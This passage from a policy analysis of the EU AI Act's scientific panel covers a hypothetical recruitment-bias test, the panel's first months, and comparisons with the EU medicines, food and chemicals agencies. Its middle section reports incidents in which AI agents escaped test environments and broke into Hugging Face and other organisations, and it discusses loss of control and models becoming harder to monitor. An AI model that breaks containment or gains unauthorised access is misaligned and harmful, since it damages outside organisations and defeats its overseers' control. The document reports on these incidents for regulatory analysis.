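Article 69(3) also requires the Commission to facilitate timely access to the experts and to coordinate their work with the Union AI testing support structures, which the Commission designates under Article 84 to test AI systems and give technical advice. The Commission's original proposal, in a document from the Council of the European Union, would have deleted this paragraph, but the legislators kept it, as the current text on ai-act-law.eu shows. The paragraph gives authorities at least a general argument against long delays,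 since Article 14 limits only the time for deciding on a request.

### A recruitment tool that favours men

In a hypothetical case from January 2028, a software company in a small member state launches a tool that reads job applications and shortlists candidates. It runs on a general-purpose model from an American company. A trade union complains that the tool favours men. The national authority has five technical staff, none of whom has tested a language model.

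The Act lists recruitment tools as high-risk systems, but its main requirements for them apply only from 2 December 2027. If the tool were already on the market by then, the requirements would cover it only after a significant change to its design.

If one company had made both the model and the tool, instead of two unrelated companies, the AI Office would supervise the tool's provider. The authority could then ask the Office to assess a suspected breach, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it would use its powers. The authority would still supervise the employers who use the tool.

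The authority asks whether the fault lies in the model or in what the software company built around it. With the panel's help, it writes 1,000 applications and submits each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. It then repeats the test, changing one part of the tool at a time. The company's instructions to the model contain 20 examples of successful candidates, 17 of them men, so the examples are an obvious part to change.

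| What the authority tests | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool as sold | 46% | 34% | 12 |
| The tool without the 20 examples | 42% | 40% | 2 |
| The tool with a different company's model | 45% | 35% | 10 |
| The original model with plain instructions | 41% | 39% | 2 |

These results suggest that the product causes the gap, because the gap almost disappears without the examples but remains with a different model. If the original model had shown a 12-point gap with plain instructions and other models had not, the model would be the more likely cause. Real cases may be less clear, because a badly designed product can make a model's slight bias much worse.

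Panel members could help the authority design the test and judge whether a gap of two points is more than chance. They could also warn it about mistakes a newcomer might make. For example, the American company may have updated its model since the union complained, in which case the authority would be testing a different version from the one the job applicants faced.

The authority still needs its own powers to require the software company to hand over documentation and data, and to decide whether the company has broken the law and what it must do about it. The authority can act before the panel answers, because the software company is responsible for its high-risk product whatever the source of the fault. The panel's answer mainly affects the remedy. The company can replace 20 examples in an afternoon, but it may be unable to correct a fault in someone else's model, and other products built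 on that model may have the same problem.

If the model is at fault, the authority cannot order the American company to change it, because only the Commission supervises models. It has other options:

- If it can't finish its investigation without information about the model, and has made all appropriate efforts to get it, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75(3). The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.
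- It can ask the Commission to use its own powers over the model's provider.
- The panel members who found the fault could propose a qualified alert if they suspected a risk at Union level, though they would need 28 more votes.

The authority would do better to use Article 75(3) than to have the panel request the provider's documents, because the rapporteur and contributors could not pass those documents on to the authority.

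### No published requests so far

The Commission has not published any request from a national authority. Its official page on the panel, *AI Scientific Panel*, listed none on 5 November 2026, and its account of the November meeting mentions only work on general-purpose models.

National authorities may have asked for help without the public knowing, because the secretariat has to publish the panel's opinions but not the requests that lead to them. An opinion could also stay secret for a time, because the call for experts allows exceptions to publication under the EU's law on access to documents, which protects investigations.

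National authorities have probably made few requests, if any, because the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. But they already have other work that would suit the panel. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. According to a recital of the Digital Omnibus, precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. An authority may not know the state of the art, but the Commission recruited panel members for their knowledge of filters and safety training.

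Providers whose generative systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December that year to mark their output as artificial in a form that machines can detect. An authority could also ask the panel whether a company's watermark survives when someone crops or compresses an image.

### Whether the panel has the right expertise

High-risk products use many kinds of AI. The Digital Omnibus added a list of technologies to the Act for the organisations that certify these products. Only one of its eight entries covers generative AI and systems built on general-purpose models. The others include expert systems, which follow rules written by people, and machine learning on tables of data, sound or images. The Commission chose the panel mainly for expertise in the technologies under that one entry, though the list does not show how many products use each technology. An expert on how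 chatbots deceive their users may be little help with a credit score calculated from a table of past loans.

The panel suits products like the recruitment tool better, because they rely mostly on a general-purpose model. Its members also know methods that are useful for other systems, such as changing one part at a time, and the call covered discrimination and fundamental rights. But the authority would also need to know whether the tool's criteria were relevant to the job, a question for specialists in personnel selection and employment law. It would do best to ask the panel a narrow question about the model and get advice on the rest elsewhere.

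The Commission has few ways to fill gaps in the panel's knowledge during its term. The reserve list cannot provide an expert on medical imaging for a single case, and a hearing would be too public for most investigations. The testing support structures may be more useful, and authorities may also need them for equipment, because the panel has no computers of its own. The Commission told national officials that assessing general-purpose AI takes large clusters of graphics processors, whereas ordinary servers are enough for rule-based systems.

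The gap will matter more after the panel's first term, which ends around 1 June 2028. By then the high-risk requirements will have applied to recruitment tools for only six months, and they will not apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products until about two months after the term ends. The Commission can therefore close most of the gap in its next call for experts by adding an area for high-risk products. The panel is limited to 60 members, however, so each specialist in medical devices or hiring would take a seat that could have gone to someone who tests frontier models.

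## The panel's first six months

Two incidents shaped much of the panel's work between June and early December 2026. In both, AI models under test broke into other organisations' systems. The incidents became public in July, just before the panel's power to send alerts took effect on 2 August.

### From June to the special meeting of 9 October

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June. It describes the meeting of 23 November as the panel's second regular one, but gives no date or agenda for the first, either in its account of the November meeting or on its page about the panel. The first meeting must have taken place online, because the panel did not meet in person until November. Members may have used it to nominate their chair and vice-chair, whose names were on the Commission's page by 5 November.

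Both July incidents began in companies' own tests. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI called this an unprecedented security incident, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

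On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty. The Commission lists the subjects as incidents of loss of control, recursive self-improvement and the "monitorability" of models, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, members warned Virkkunen that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate. They also said that many incidents might be going unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from the objectives their designers had set.

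These warnings were serious but did not amount to a qualified alert, because they concerned the industry as a whole. An alert must be about a particular model and needs 31 votes. Such advice is quick to give, but the AI Office has no deadline for responding to it.

On the same day, Virkkunen said publicly that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). This is compatible with what the experts told her, since the rules can be adequate even if companies' practices are poor. But if many incidents go unreported, either providers are breaking their duty to report them or the duty does not cover incidents during tests.

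### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 AI companies, including several Chinese ones, and covered possible copyright infringement as well as safety. In her opening remarks to the panel in October, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they covered three safety topics: security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of; external evaluation; and how companies monitor the use of their models. Nemko, a testing and certification company, pointed out that the requests were not findings against anyone.

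The later requests concerned the incidents themselves.

| Request in 2026 | Recipients | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| August | more than 30 AI companies | security and containment, external evaluation, monitoring of use, copyright |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | details of the breaches, and whether they hit organisations based in the EU |
| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | all cases in which a model breached containment, effects in the EU, changes in the companies' practices, and whether new models are harder to monitor |

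The details of the October request are the hardest to determine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic that month. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had first judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

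However, some of the October coverage may describe the August requests. When Virkkunen spoke in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the same three safety topics as in August. On 12 October, Inside IT reported that she had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients; the Commission had previously confirmed only the number of companies. But Bloomberg's sources describe separate questions about the breaches, so an October request probably existed. If it did not, the AI Office waited until November to formally question the companies about incidents they had disclosed in July.

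The November request is better documented and most closely matches the panel's contribution. The European Commission says that since 9 October the panel has contributed questions to the requests to the two companies, but it does not specify which questions came from members and which from Commission staff. By asking about all breaches of containment, the Office could learn about incidents that the companies had never made public, one of the members' concerns in October.

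The question about monitoring may also have come from the panel. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission wanted information about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel had discussed the same subject on 9 October. But the Commission's own summary of the questions omits this one, so its connection to the panel is only likely.

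### The November meetings

The panel's chair and vice-chair joined the advisory forum's second meeting on 16 November (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). Two days later, at the AI Board's tenth meeting, the leaders of the panel and the forum discussed with the Board how the three bodies could work together. The meeting also covered recent developments in AI technology (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026).

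The full panel met on 23 November, in Brussels and online. In the morning, the AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and the priorities for which it needed scientific input. It also invited them to propose other topics to discuss with the Office. In the afternoon, members worked on the scope of their first projects, on subjects ranging from evaluations to loss of control.

Almost six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding exactly what to work on. This is slow for a field in which companies release new frontier models every few months, but there are some good reasons for it. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for less than four months, most panel members have full-time jobs elsewhere, and the incidents gave the panel urgent work that nobody had planned for. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are the only concrete product the Commission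 has described so far. In its account of the November meeting, the Commission mentions no opinion, benchmark or evaluation method from the panel.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

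### Whether the panel has sent an alert

As of 6 December 2026, there is no public record of a qualified alert. The Commission does not mention one in its account of the November meeting or on its page about the panel, and none appears in the press coverage of the two incidents.

This does not prove that the panel never sent one, because the Commission probably has no duty to publish alerts. A request for information is also one of the measures the AI Office can take after an alert, so a confidential alert could in principle have led to the autumn requests. But the Office more likely acted on its own initiative. The Commission publicised the panel's questions, and it would have been odd to mention those but leave out a formal warning on the same subject. The Office would also have had to inform the AI Board, which represents all 27 member states, before taking any measures in response to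 an alert, and that would have made the alert hard to keep secret.

### Whether the facts met either ground

Ground (a) requires a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, and the incidents made the risk unusually concrete. Models had already broken into real organisations, and the companies had identified their own models as the cause. Panel members would not have needed an experiment to connect the harm to a model, whereas they would need one for a chatbot suspected of shifting political opinions.

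The case for a Union-level risk is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the incident affected customers in the EU. For Anthropic, the public reports do not establish whether any of the three organisations was European. In November, the Commission was still asking both companies about effects in the EU. The November open letter that Uuk summarised refers to attacks on "European IT systems" in loss-of-control incidents, but the summary does not identify them.

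An alert is about risk, however, so the panel does not have to wait for a European victim. A model that can break into three organisations without being asked could presumably do the same to a company in the EU. Virkkunen has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur.

If the risk must also be systemic, this type of risk could count, because the Commission includes loss of control and cyber offence among systemic risks, according to Fortune (2026). The panel would still have to link the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press called the Hugging Face incident the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. This is weak evidence that earlier models lacked the ability, since companies may not have tested them in the same way or may have missed earlier cases. Panel members could get better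 evidence by comparing how often an older and a newer model leave the permitted area of the same simulated network.

The panel would also have to distinguish the model's own risks from those created by testing it. If a company switches off safeguards to measure what a model can do, and then fails to contain it, customers using the finished product may face much less risk than the test created. An alert would have to specify which version of the model it concerned and explain why the danger was not just the result of poor security in one laboratory.

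"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and the OpenAI incident very probably met it. The Anthropic incident probably did too, though its connection to the EU was weaker. An alert that a model belonged in the systemic-risk class would have been less useful, because both companies' leading models are presumably already in that class due to their training compute. Such an alert would have made sense only if a company had been testing a new model without notifying the Commission as required, and there is no public evidence of that.

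### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can act on these incidents, because the models were still in testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exception.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

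A Commission official who spoke to Euronews anonymously took a different view. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy. The exclusion lets companies experiment without regulatory paperwork, and that reason is much weaker once an experiment harms people outside the company. But Scannell's reading fits the wording better. The exclusion ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and an effect on the market is neither. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and OpenAI presumably did not intend the agent to break into Hugging Face.

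Article 2(8) makes one exception, for testing in real-world conditions. That exception also fits badly, because the Act defines such testing as something a company sets up outside the laboratory to gather data, and it would be strange to treat an accident as such a test.

The duties on risk assessment give the Commission a better argument. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Providers may also have to notify the Commission about such a model before training ends. These rules would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises a similar argument about Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. According to that argument, the AI Office has a legal basis for some oversight if Anthropic plans to deploy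 the model in the EU, because the Act addresses systemic risks from offensive cyber capabilities throughout a model's life, including pre-training.

Bloomberg's sources appear to rely on this argument when they say, as Stanciuc reports, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument does not depend on an escaped agent being a product, because the fault would be the company's failure to foresee and contain the danger. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) supports the point that the research exceptions have limits. Researchers whose work falls outside those exceptions must comply with all applicable obligations, even if they work in the United States. However, the paper mainly discusses the burden on researchers, not models that escape.

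Scannell's side can reply that Article 55 cannot apply where Article 2(8) makes the whole Act inapplicable. The two provisions are easiest to reconcile if the company's duties depend on the release date. On that reading, the company has no duties under the Act for its tests before release. Once it places the model on the EU market, it must be able to show that it dealt with the risks from development, and the AI Office can ask about a test that went wrong months earlier.

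This reading would let the Commission investigate the tests of a model that later went on sale in Europe, but not those of a model that the company abandoned after the incident. The harm to the victims would be the same, but in the second case they would have to rely on other laws. In the United States, for instance, a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

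The dispute has not stopped the AI Office from gathering facts, since OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to its requests. They did not necessarily accept that the Act covers their tests by replying, and either could still contest a fine on that ground. The uncertainty matters less for the panel, which could base an alert on a version of the model already on sale and use the incident as evidence of what that version can do.

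### What an alert would have added

An alert would have been most useful in August. Both incidents were already public, and an alert would have given the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The Office seems instead to have relied at first on documents the companies volunteered, and it didn't formally question them about the breaches until October or November.

The gain might have been a few weeks or two months. It might also have been nothing, because the Office had already asked providers about containment in its August requests and could have cited those as its response to the alert. There is also no public sign that the panel had its working methods in place by then, and 31 votes would have been hard to collect in August.

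By October an alert would have been less useful because the AI Office already knew about both incidents and had begun to act. Panel members' knowledge came largely from the companies' own disclosures, which the Office could also read. Contributing questions was a sensible choice at that point because it required no majority, avoided a formal accusation against either company, and let specialists influence the Office's questions within weeks.

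However, it did not give the panel a formal role in what happens next. Three members would advise on any measures that followed an alert, but the Office can assess the companies' replies without the panel.

An alert could also give the Commission a technical judgement it may need in any formal proceedings. The companies might argue that their test set-ups were at fault and have since been repaired, and that the models on sale are safe. A majority of the panel could explain whether the models' own capabilities made the breaches possible and whether the released versions have the same capabilities. This would help the Commission decide whether to ask only for better containment or also for changes to the models, though it would not settle the dispute about testing.

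The threat of an alert may also matter if the Commission hesitates. The open letter calls on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The panel cannot order any of these steps, but with 31 votes it could require the AI Office to decide whether to take further measures. The members would have a much better basis for such a vote if the Office showed them the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it has no obligation to do.

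## What the EU's food, medicines and chemicals committees show

For decades, the EU has made decisions about food, medicines and chemicals on the advice of outside experts. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened in 1995, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002 and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in 2007. Like the AI panel, they depend on scientists who mostly have jobs elsewhere. Companies with a lot of money at stake have gone to court over how EU institutions used such advice, so judges have already answered some questions that the AI Act leaves open.

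### How the three agencies use experts

EFSA is separate from the Commission. The European Parliament and Council gave it a Management Board, an executive director with staff, an advisory forum, and a Scientific Committee with specialised panels. According to one of EFSA's appointment decisions, the board appoints panel members on the director's proposal after an open call. EFSA's *Report on the Outcome of the Call for Expressions of Interest* lists separate panels for biological hazards, contaminants, genetically modified organisms, plant health and other subjects. A question about salmonella therefore goes to specialists in biological hazards, whereas all 60 members of the AI panel vote on every alert.

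EFSA's panels can organise public hearings themselves, and the Scientific Committee keeps their opinions consistent with one another. EFSA can give an opinion on its own initiative. For products that need approval, such as food additives and genetically modified crops, the company that wants to sell them must submit the studies first.

EMA's main body is the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP). Member states appoint its members for renewable three-year terms after consulting EMA's Management Board, and most members work for national medicines regulators. The founding regulation gives the CHMP sole responsibility for preparing EMA's opinions on human medicines, according to the extracts in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024). A company that wants to sell a medicine throughout the EU under a single authorisation applies to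 EMA, and the CHMP assesses its trial results. The Commission has 15 days to decide after receiving the committee's final opinion.

A company that receives a negative opinion can ask the CHMP to re-examine the application. It has 15 days to make the request and 60 days to give detailed grounds, both counted from receipt of the opinion. The committee must then appoint a different rapporteur and may use only the data it already had. A company that is the subject of a qualified alert has no such right, though an alert decides much less than an opinion on a medicine.

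EMA's drug-safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), monitors medicines already on sale. Companies and national authorities have to report suspected side effects to an EU database, and the committee looks for patterns in the reports. In an urgent review, it must make a reasoned recommendation within 60 days of receiving the information. This is probably the closest counterpart to the AI panel's alerts, because both concern products that people may already be using. But the PRAC receives a steady supply of reports, while the AI panel has no right to see the serious-incident reports that providers send to the AI Office.

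ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment advises on how dangerous a chemical is and whether its use should be restricted. ECHA's Management Board appoints the committee's members from candidates that member states nominate. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, makes companies register data on a substance before they sell it in quantities of a tonne or more a year. National authorities, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepare the case for a restriction.

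| | EFSA panels | EMA committees | ECHA risk committee | AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | EFSA's board, after an open call | mostly member states | ECHA's board, from member states' nominees | the Commission, after an open call |
| Staff and data | EFSA's scientists and data | EMA's staff, national regulators, side-effect reports | ECHA's staff and registration data | secretariat run by the AI Office and Joint Research Centre |
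| Who supplies the evidence | applicants, for products that need approval | applicants and companies with medicines on sale | companies, and authorities that propose restrictions | members, or providers if the Commission asks them |
| Opinion required before a decision | for most product approvals | for EU-wide authorisation | for most restrictions, authorisations and EU-wide hazard labels | no |
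| What is public | opinions, minutes, declarations of interests | assessment reports, minutes, declarations | opinions, minutes, declarations | most opinions, declarations; probably not alerts |

The biggest difference is in the fourth row. The Commission cannot authorise a medicine for the whole EU until the CHMP has given its opinion. But the Commission can designate an AI model as a systemic risk, or order a provider to withdraw one, without consulting the scientific panel.

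### The legal weight of a scientific opinion

These committees' opinions do not bind the Commission. But if its draft decision on a medicine departs from EMA's opinion, EMA's founding regulation requires the Commission to attach a detailed explanation. REACH has a similar rule for draft restrictions that depart from ECHA's opinions.

The EU courts have gone further, and their best-known ruling on the subject is *Pfizer Animal Health* of September 2002. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Segnana (2002) analysed it together with a parallel case. Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned the practice because bacteria in animals might become resistant to the drug and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Related antibiotics that doctors might one day need could then stop working.

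The Commission asked the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, a predecessor of EFSA's panels, for its view. In July 1998 the committee concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and that nobody could make a full risk assessment without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats. The committee replied only that the study contained no new information.

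In December 1998 the Council of the EU nevertheless withdrew the authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban, partly because the Council had reached a different conclusion from the experts. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims (UNEP, 2002).

The court considered the experts' role advisory. In its view, scientists have neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility, so elected governments and the institutions answerable to them must decide how much risk society should accept. But an institution that disregards a scientific opinion must explain why by comparing its own findings with those in the opinion, and its reasons must be at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion. The Council met this standard because it had drawn on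 parts of the committee's own analysis and on other studies.

The parallel case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), concerned a different antibiotic, on which the Commission had not obtained an opinion. The Court of First Instance allowed this only because the circumstances were exceptional. It held that when the facts are particularly complex, the institutions should normally consult the EU's designated scientific committee, even if the law does not expressly oblige them to. The court also required scientific advice on consumer health to be based on excellence, independence and transparency.

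### *Pfizer* and a closed alert

Suppose the AI panel sends an alert that a model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, and the AI Office closes it two weeks later without explanation. The panel's members could reasonably argue, based on the *Pfizer* judgment, that the Office must give them scientific reasons for closing the alert.

An alert looks more like the formal opinion in *Pfizer* than like the committee's brief remark about the rats, because it needs the support of a majority of the panel's members and must give reasons under the AI Act. The court did not treat the remark as a scientific opinion, because the committee had not adopted it under its rules of procedure and had given no reasons. The court also refused to accept a committee of national officials as a source of scientific advice, because that committee was not independent and did not publish its analysis. An unpublished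 assessment by AI Office staff would have the same weaknesses.

The argument has several problems. In *Pfizer*, the institutions had adopted a ban, a legal act whose reasons a court could examine. Closing an alert changes no one's legal position, so a court may not regard it as a decision that anyone can challenge. The panel is also not a legal person and presumably cannot sue. A non-profit or a worried user would have to show that the closure concerned them directly and individually, which is very difficult. A member state would not have to show this, but it might never learn that the alert existed.

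An alert is also a weaker claim than a scientific opinion. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk, and the AI Office could agree that the suspicion was reasonable but prefer to use its time on a more dangerous model. Under *Pfizer*, that judgement about priorities is for the institution to make. The duty to give comparable scientific reasons fits best if the Office closes an alert because it thinks the panel's experiment was wrong, in which case it should be able to explain the mistake.

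The AI Office is therefore unlikely to have to explain every closed alert under *Pfizer*, but the case could matter a good deal when the Commission acts. If the panel published an opinion that a model was well behind the frontier and the Commission designated it anyway, the provider could ask a court whether the Commission had answered the panel's evidence at the same technical level. If the Commission took a model off the market without consulting the panel, the provider might also object on the basis of *Alpharma*. The Commission could reply that the AI Act gives it other ways to obtain independent expertise, and it would have a good chance of winning if it had used them.

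Members who only want an explanation can complain to the European Ombudsman, which is easier than going to court. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU bodies and accepts complaints from any citizen or resident of the EU. It cannot reopen an alert, but could recommend that the AI Office give reasons.

### The 2012 audit of four agencies

The older agencies' rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than the AI panel's, largely because of a series of embarrassments. Press reports about experts with industry ties led the European Parliament to ask the EU's auditors in May 2011 to examine how the agencies dealt with such conflicts. Parliament must also approve each agency's accounts every year. It postponed approving the 2010 accounts of EMA and EFSA, partly because it was dissatisfied with how they managed conflicts.

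The European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) covered EMA, EFSA, ECHA and the EU's aviation safety agency. The auditors examined policies, declarations and some individual files up to October 2011, and concluded that none of the four agencies managed conflicts of interest adequately. EMA and EFSA had the most advanced rules. ECHA's policy had significant gaps for its staff and appeal board, and the aviation agency had no policy of its own. The European Parliament's *Special report 15/2012 (2011 discharge)* repeats these conclusions.

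Some of the cases were quite basic failures:

- ECHA kept its staff's declarations in sealed envelopes and did not read them. One senior official had declared that they were renting an apartment to a company with many applications before the agency.
- The Commission appointed someone to an EMA committee before EMA had checked his interests. EMA then found a conflict that should have ruled him out, but had no power to dismiss him.
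- One member of an EMA committee kept attending meetings after EMA had concluded that he could not be a member. The Commission then reappointed him for three years, and his new declaration no longer mentioned the interest.
- At EMA, someone with a current grant from a company could still lead the assessment of that company's medicine.
- Most members of one EFSA scientific body had publicly supported a concept that the same body was reviewing. EFSA saw no conflict in this.

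The auditors recommended checking candidates before their appointment and assessing their declarations against clear criteria. The AI panel's rules reflect the first recommendation, because every applicant had to submit a declaration and the Commission can dismiss a member, but they do not fully reflect the second. EMA had a table that linked each type of interest to a restriction, which the auditors considered good practice. The AI panel has no such table, so neither its members nor companies can easily predict which restrictions a given interest will lead to.

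The EFSA case about a favoured concept also applies to AI. A researcher who has spent years arguing that a certain test reveals deception in models may later have to judge an alert based on that test. Even if no company has paid the researcher to hold that view, colleagues could fairly ask someone else to lead the review.

Parliament's pressure seems to have worked. By the time the auditors reported, the European Medicines Agency had begun to publish all its experts' declarations, with the risk level it assigned to each, and had introduced a procedure for members who failed to declare an interest. The AI panel has no separate accounts for Parliament to reject, because the Commission pays for it. Members of Parliament can question the Commission about conflicts of interest, but they could hardly refuse to approve all the Commission's spending because of one expert's consultancy.

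### The *D&A Pharma* judgment

In June 2018 D&A Pharma, a French company, applied to sell Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence. The CHMP gave a negative opinion in October 2019, and the company asked for a re-examination. The committee called together a group of outside experts for advice and confirmed its negative view in April 2020. The Commission refused the application that July.

One of the outside experts was running the European trial of another company's treatment for alcohol dependence. The General Court accepted this, finding that the two medicines did not compete because one was for people who wanted to stop drinking and the other for people who wanted to drink less. It also required proof that the expert had actually been biased.

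The Court of Justice disagreed on both points in March 2024. A patient can move from cutting down on drinking to giving it up, so a doctor might well prescribe one medicine in place of the other. Refusing to authorise Hopveus could therefore benefit the company whose trial the expert was running. Hopveus's maker only had to show a legitimate doubt about the expert's impartiality, not prove bias, partly because the experts deliberated in confidence and no outsider could know who had influenced whom.

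The Court also rejected the argument that a group can offset one member's conflict of interest, because that expert may sway the others before they agree on a joint opinion, even without leading the discussion. It also found that excluding the expert from the final deliberations and the vote was not enough.

The conflict was one of two defects in the procedure. EMA should also have consulted its standing advisory group on psychiatry instead of assembling a new group, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024). The Court annulled the Commission's refusal and dismissed the rest of the company's action (FRA, *CJEU Case C-291/22 P / Judgment*, 2024), but the annulment did not authorise the medicine.

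On 22 March, eight days after the judgment, the drug company Eisai announced that EMA had annulled an advisory group's opinion on Leqembi, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The group had met on 11 March, before the judgment. Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) attributed the delay in Leqembi's EU approval to the ruling and not to the product.

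The judgment casts doubt on two convenient ways for the AI panel to handle conflicts of interest. One is to have conflicted members abstain from the vote, but a member who has argued for an alert for three weeks may already have persuaded the others. The other is to exclude members only from matters involving companies they have ties to. Frontier AI companies compete for the same customers, so a member with a financial interest in OpenAI also has a reason to want restrictions on Anthropic's models. A court could see this as the same problem as in the case of the rival medicine.

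An alert is further from the final decision than the experts' advice on Hopveus was. The AI Office has to evaluate the alert and may then test the model itself, so the Commission could argue that its own investigation had removed any effect of one member's conflict of interest. This argument would be much weaker if the member had carried out the test or belonged to the team of three that advised on measures. The Court's point about experts' potentially decisive influence, which ICCL relied on when it wrote to the Commission in 2024, applies most clearly to these small teams.

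The Court accepted that EMA must balance impartiality against the need for the best scientific advice and has broad discretion in doing so, and it did not require experts to be free of all ties. But EMA may not weaken the safeguards simply to have more experts to choose from. In an earlier case, the Commission refused a medicine for a bone-marrow cancer on advice from a group that included two employees of a university hospital. The hospital controlled a cell-therapy centre that EMA's rules treated as a pharmaceutical company. A lower court annulled the refusal, but the Court of Justice held that the hospital itself was not such a company and its experts could take part, according to Agence Europe's *Court finds a university hospital cannot be considered a pharmaceutical undertaking*.

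### Cooling-off periods and EMA's current rules

EMA rewrote its conflict-of-interest rules after these judgments. Under the new policy, which has applied since 1 May 2025, EMA considers what the interest is, when it ended and what the expert will do (European Medicines Agency, 2024). The same rules now cover people whom EMA consults for a single case (European Medicines Agency, *Handling competing interests*).

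Anyone who currently works for a pharmaceutical company, advises one on general matters or owns shares in one cannot take part in EMA's work. This applies to shareholdings of any size, except those held through a diversified and independently managed fund. Members of the AI panel generally only have to declare their larger holdings.

A former employee has to wait three years before working on any of the old employer's medicines. During that time, they can serve on a committee and assess other companies' products, but cannot chair it. Similar limits apply after consultancy work and after running a company's clinical trial. The AI panel has no such waiting period.

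EMA committee members must also tell the agency as soon as they intend to work for a company, even if they have not signed a contract, and EMA excludes them from its work from that day. This rule would be especially useful for AI, because AI companies and the panel recruit from the same small group of specialists.

Two of EMA's definitions would fill gaps in the AI panel's rules. If one unit of a university makes medicines, EMA treats only that unit as a company. A similar rule for AI would keep the developers of a university's own model off the panel without excluding professors in its other departments. EMA also treats contractors that do development work for a pharmaceutical company as companies, so a testing firm is covered even if it sells no medicines.

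The rules would be much harder to apply to people who test frontier models under an agreement with the developer. Their nearest equivalent at EMA is the investigator who runs a trial for a company. An investigator can't take part in EMA's work on the tested medicine or on any other medicine for the same condition. A cancer specialist who runs one trial can still work on medicines for many other conditions. But general-purpose AI models are all meant for much the same uses, so copying the rule literally could bar evaluators from work on every frontier model.

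When expertise is rare, EMA can invite someone with a conflict of interest as an "expert witness", who gives evidence in writing or in person but does not join the deliberations. The company can attend and question the witness. The same arrangement would suit evaluators who work at AI companies, if the AI panel could hear them in private.

Strict rules can also exclude people with useful expertise. EFA, a European federation of allergy and asthma patients' groups, warned that EMA's new policy could exclude patient representatives who have advised drug companies on what patients need. There are few such people, and their advice to companies may be the reason they know the subject well. The same is true of many people who understand how frontier laboratories test their models.

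### Glyphosate

Good procedures do not prevent disputes about the science. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup and many other weedkillers, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. EFSA's staff and national experts, rather than one of its scientific panels, reached this conclusion in a review based on a German draft.

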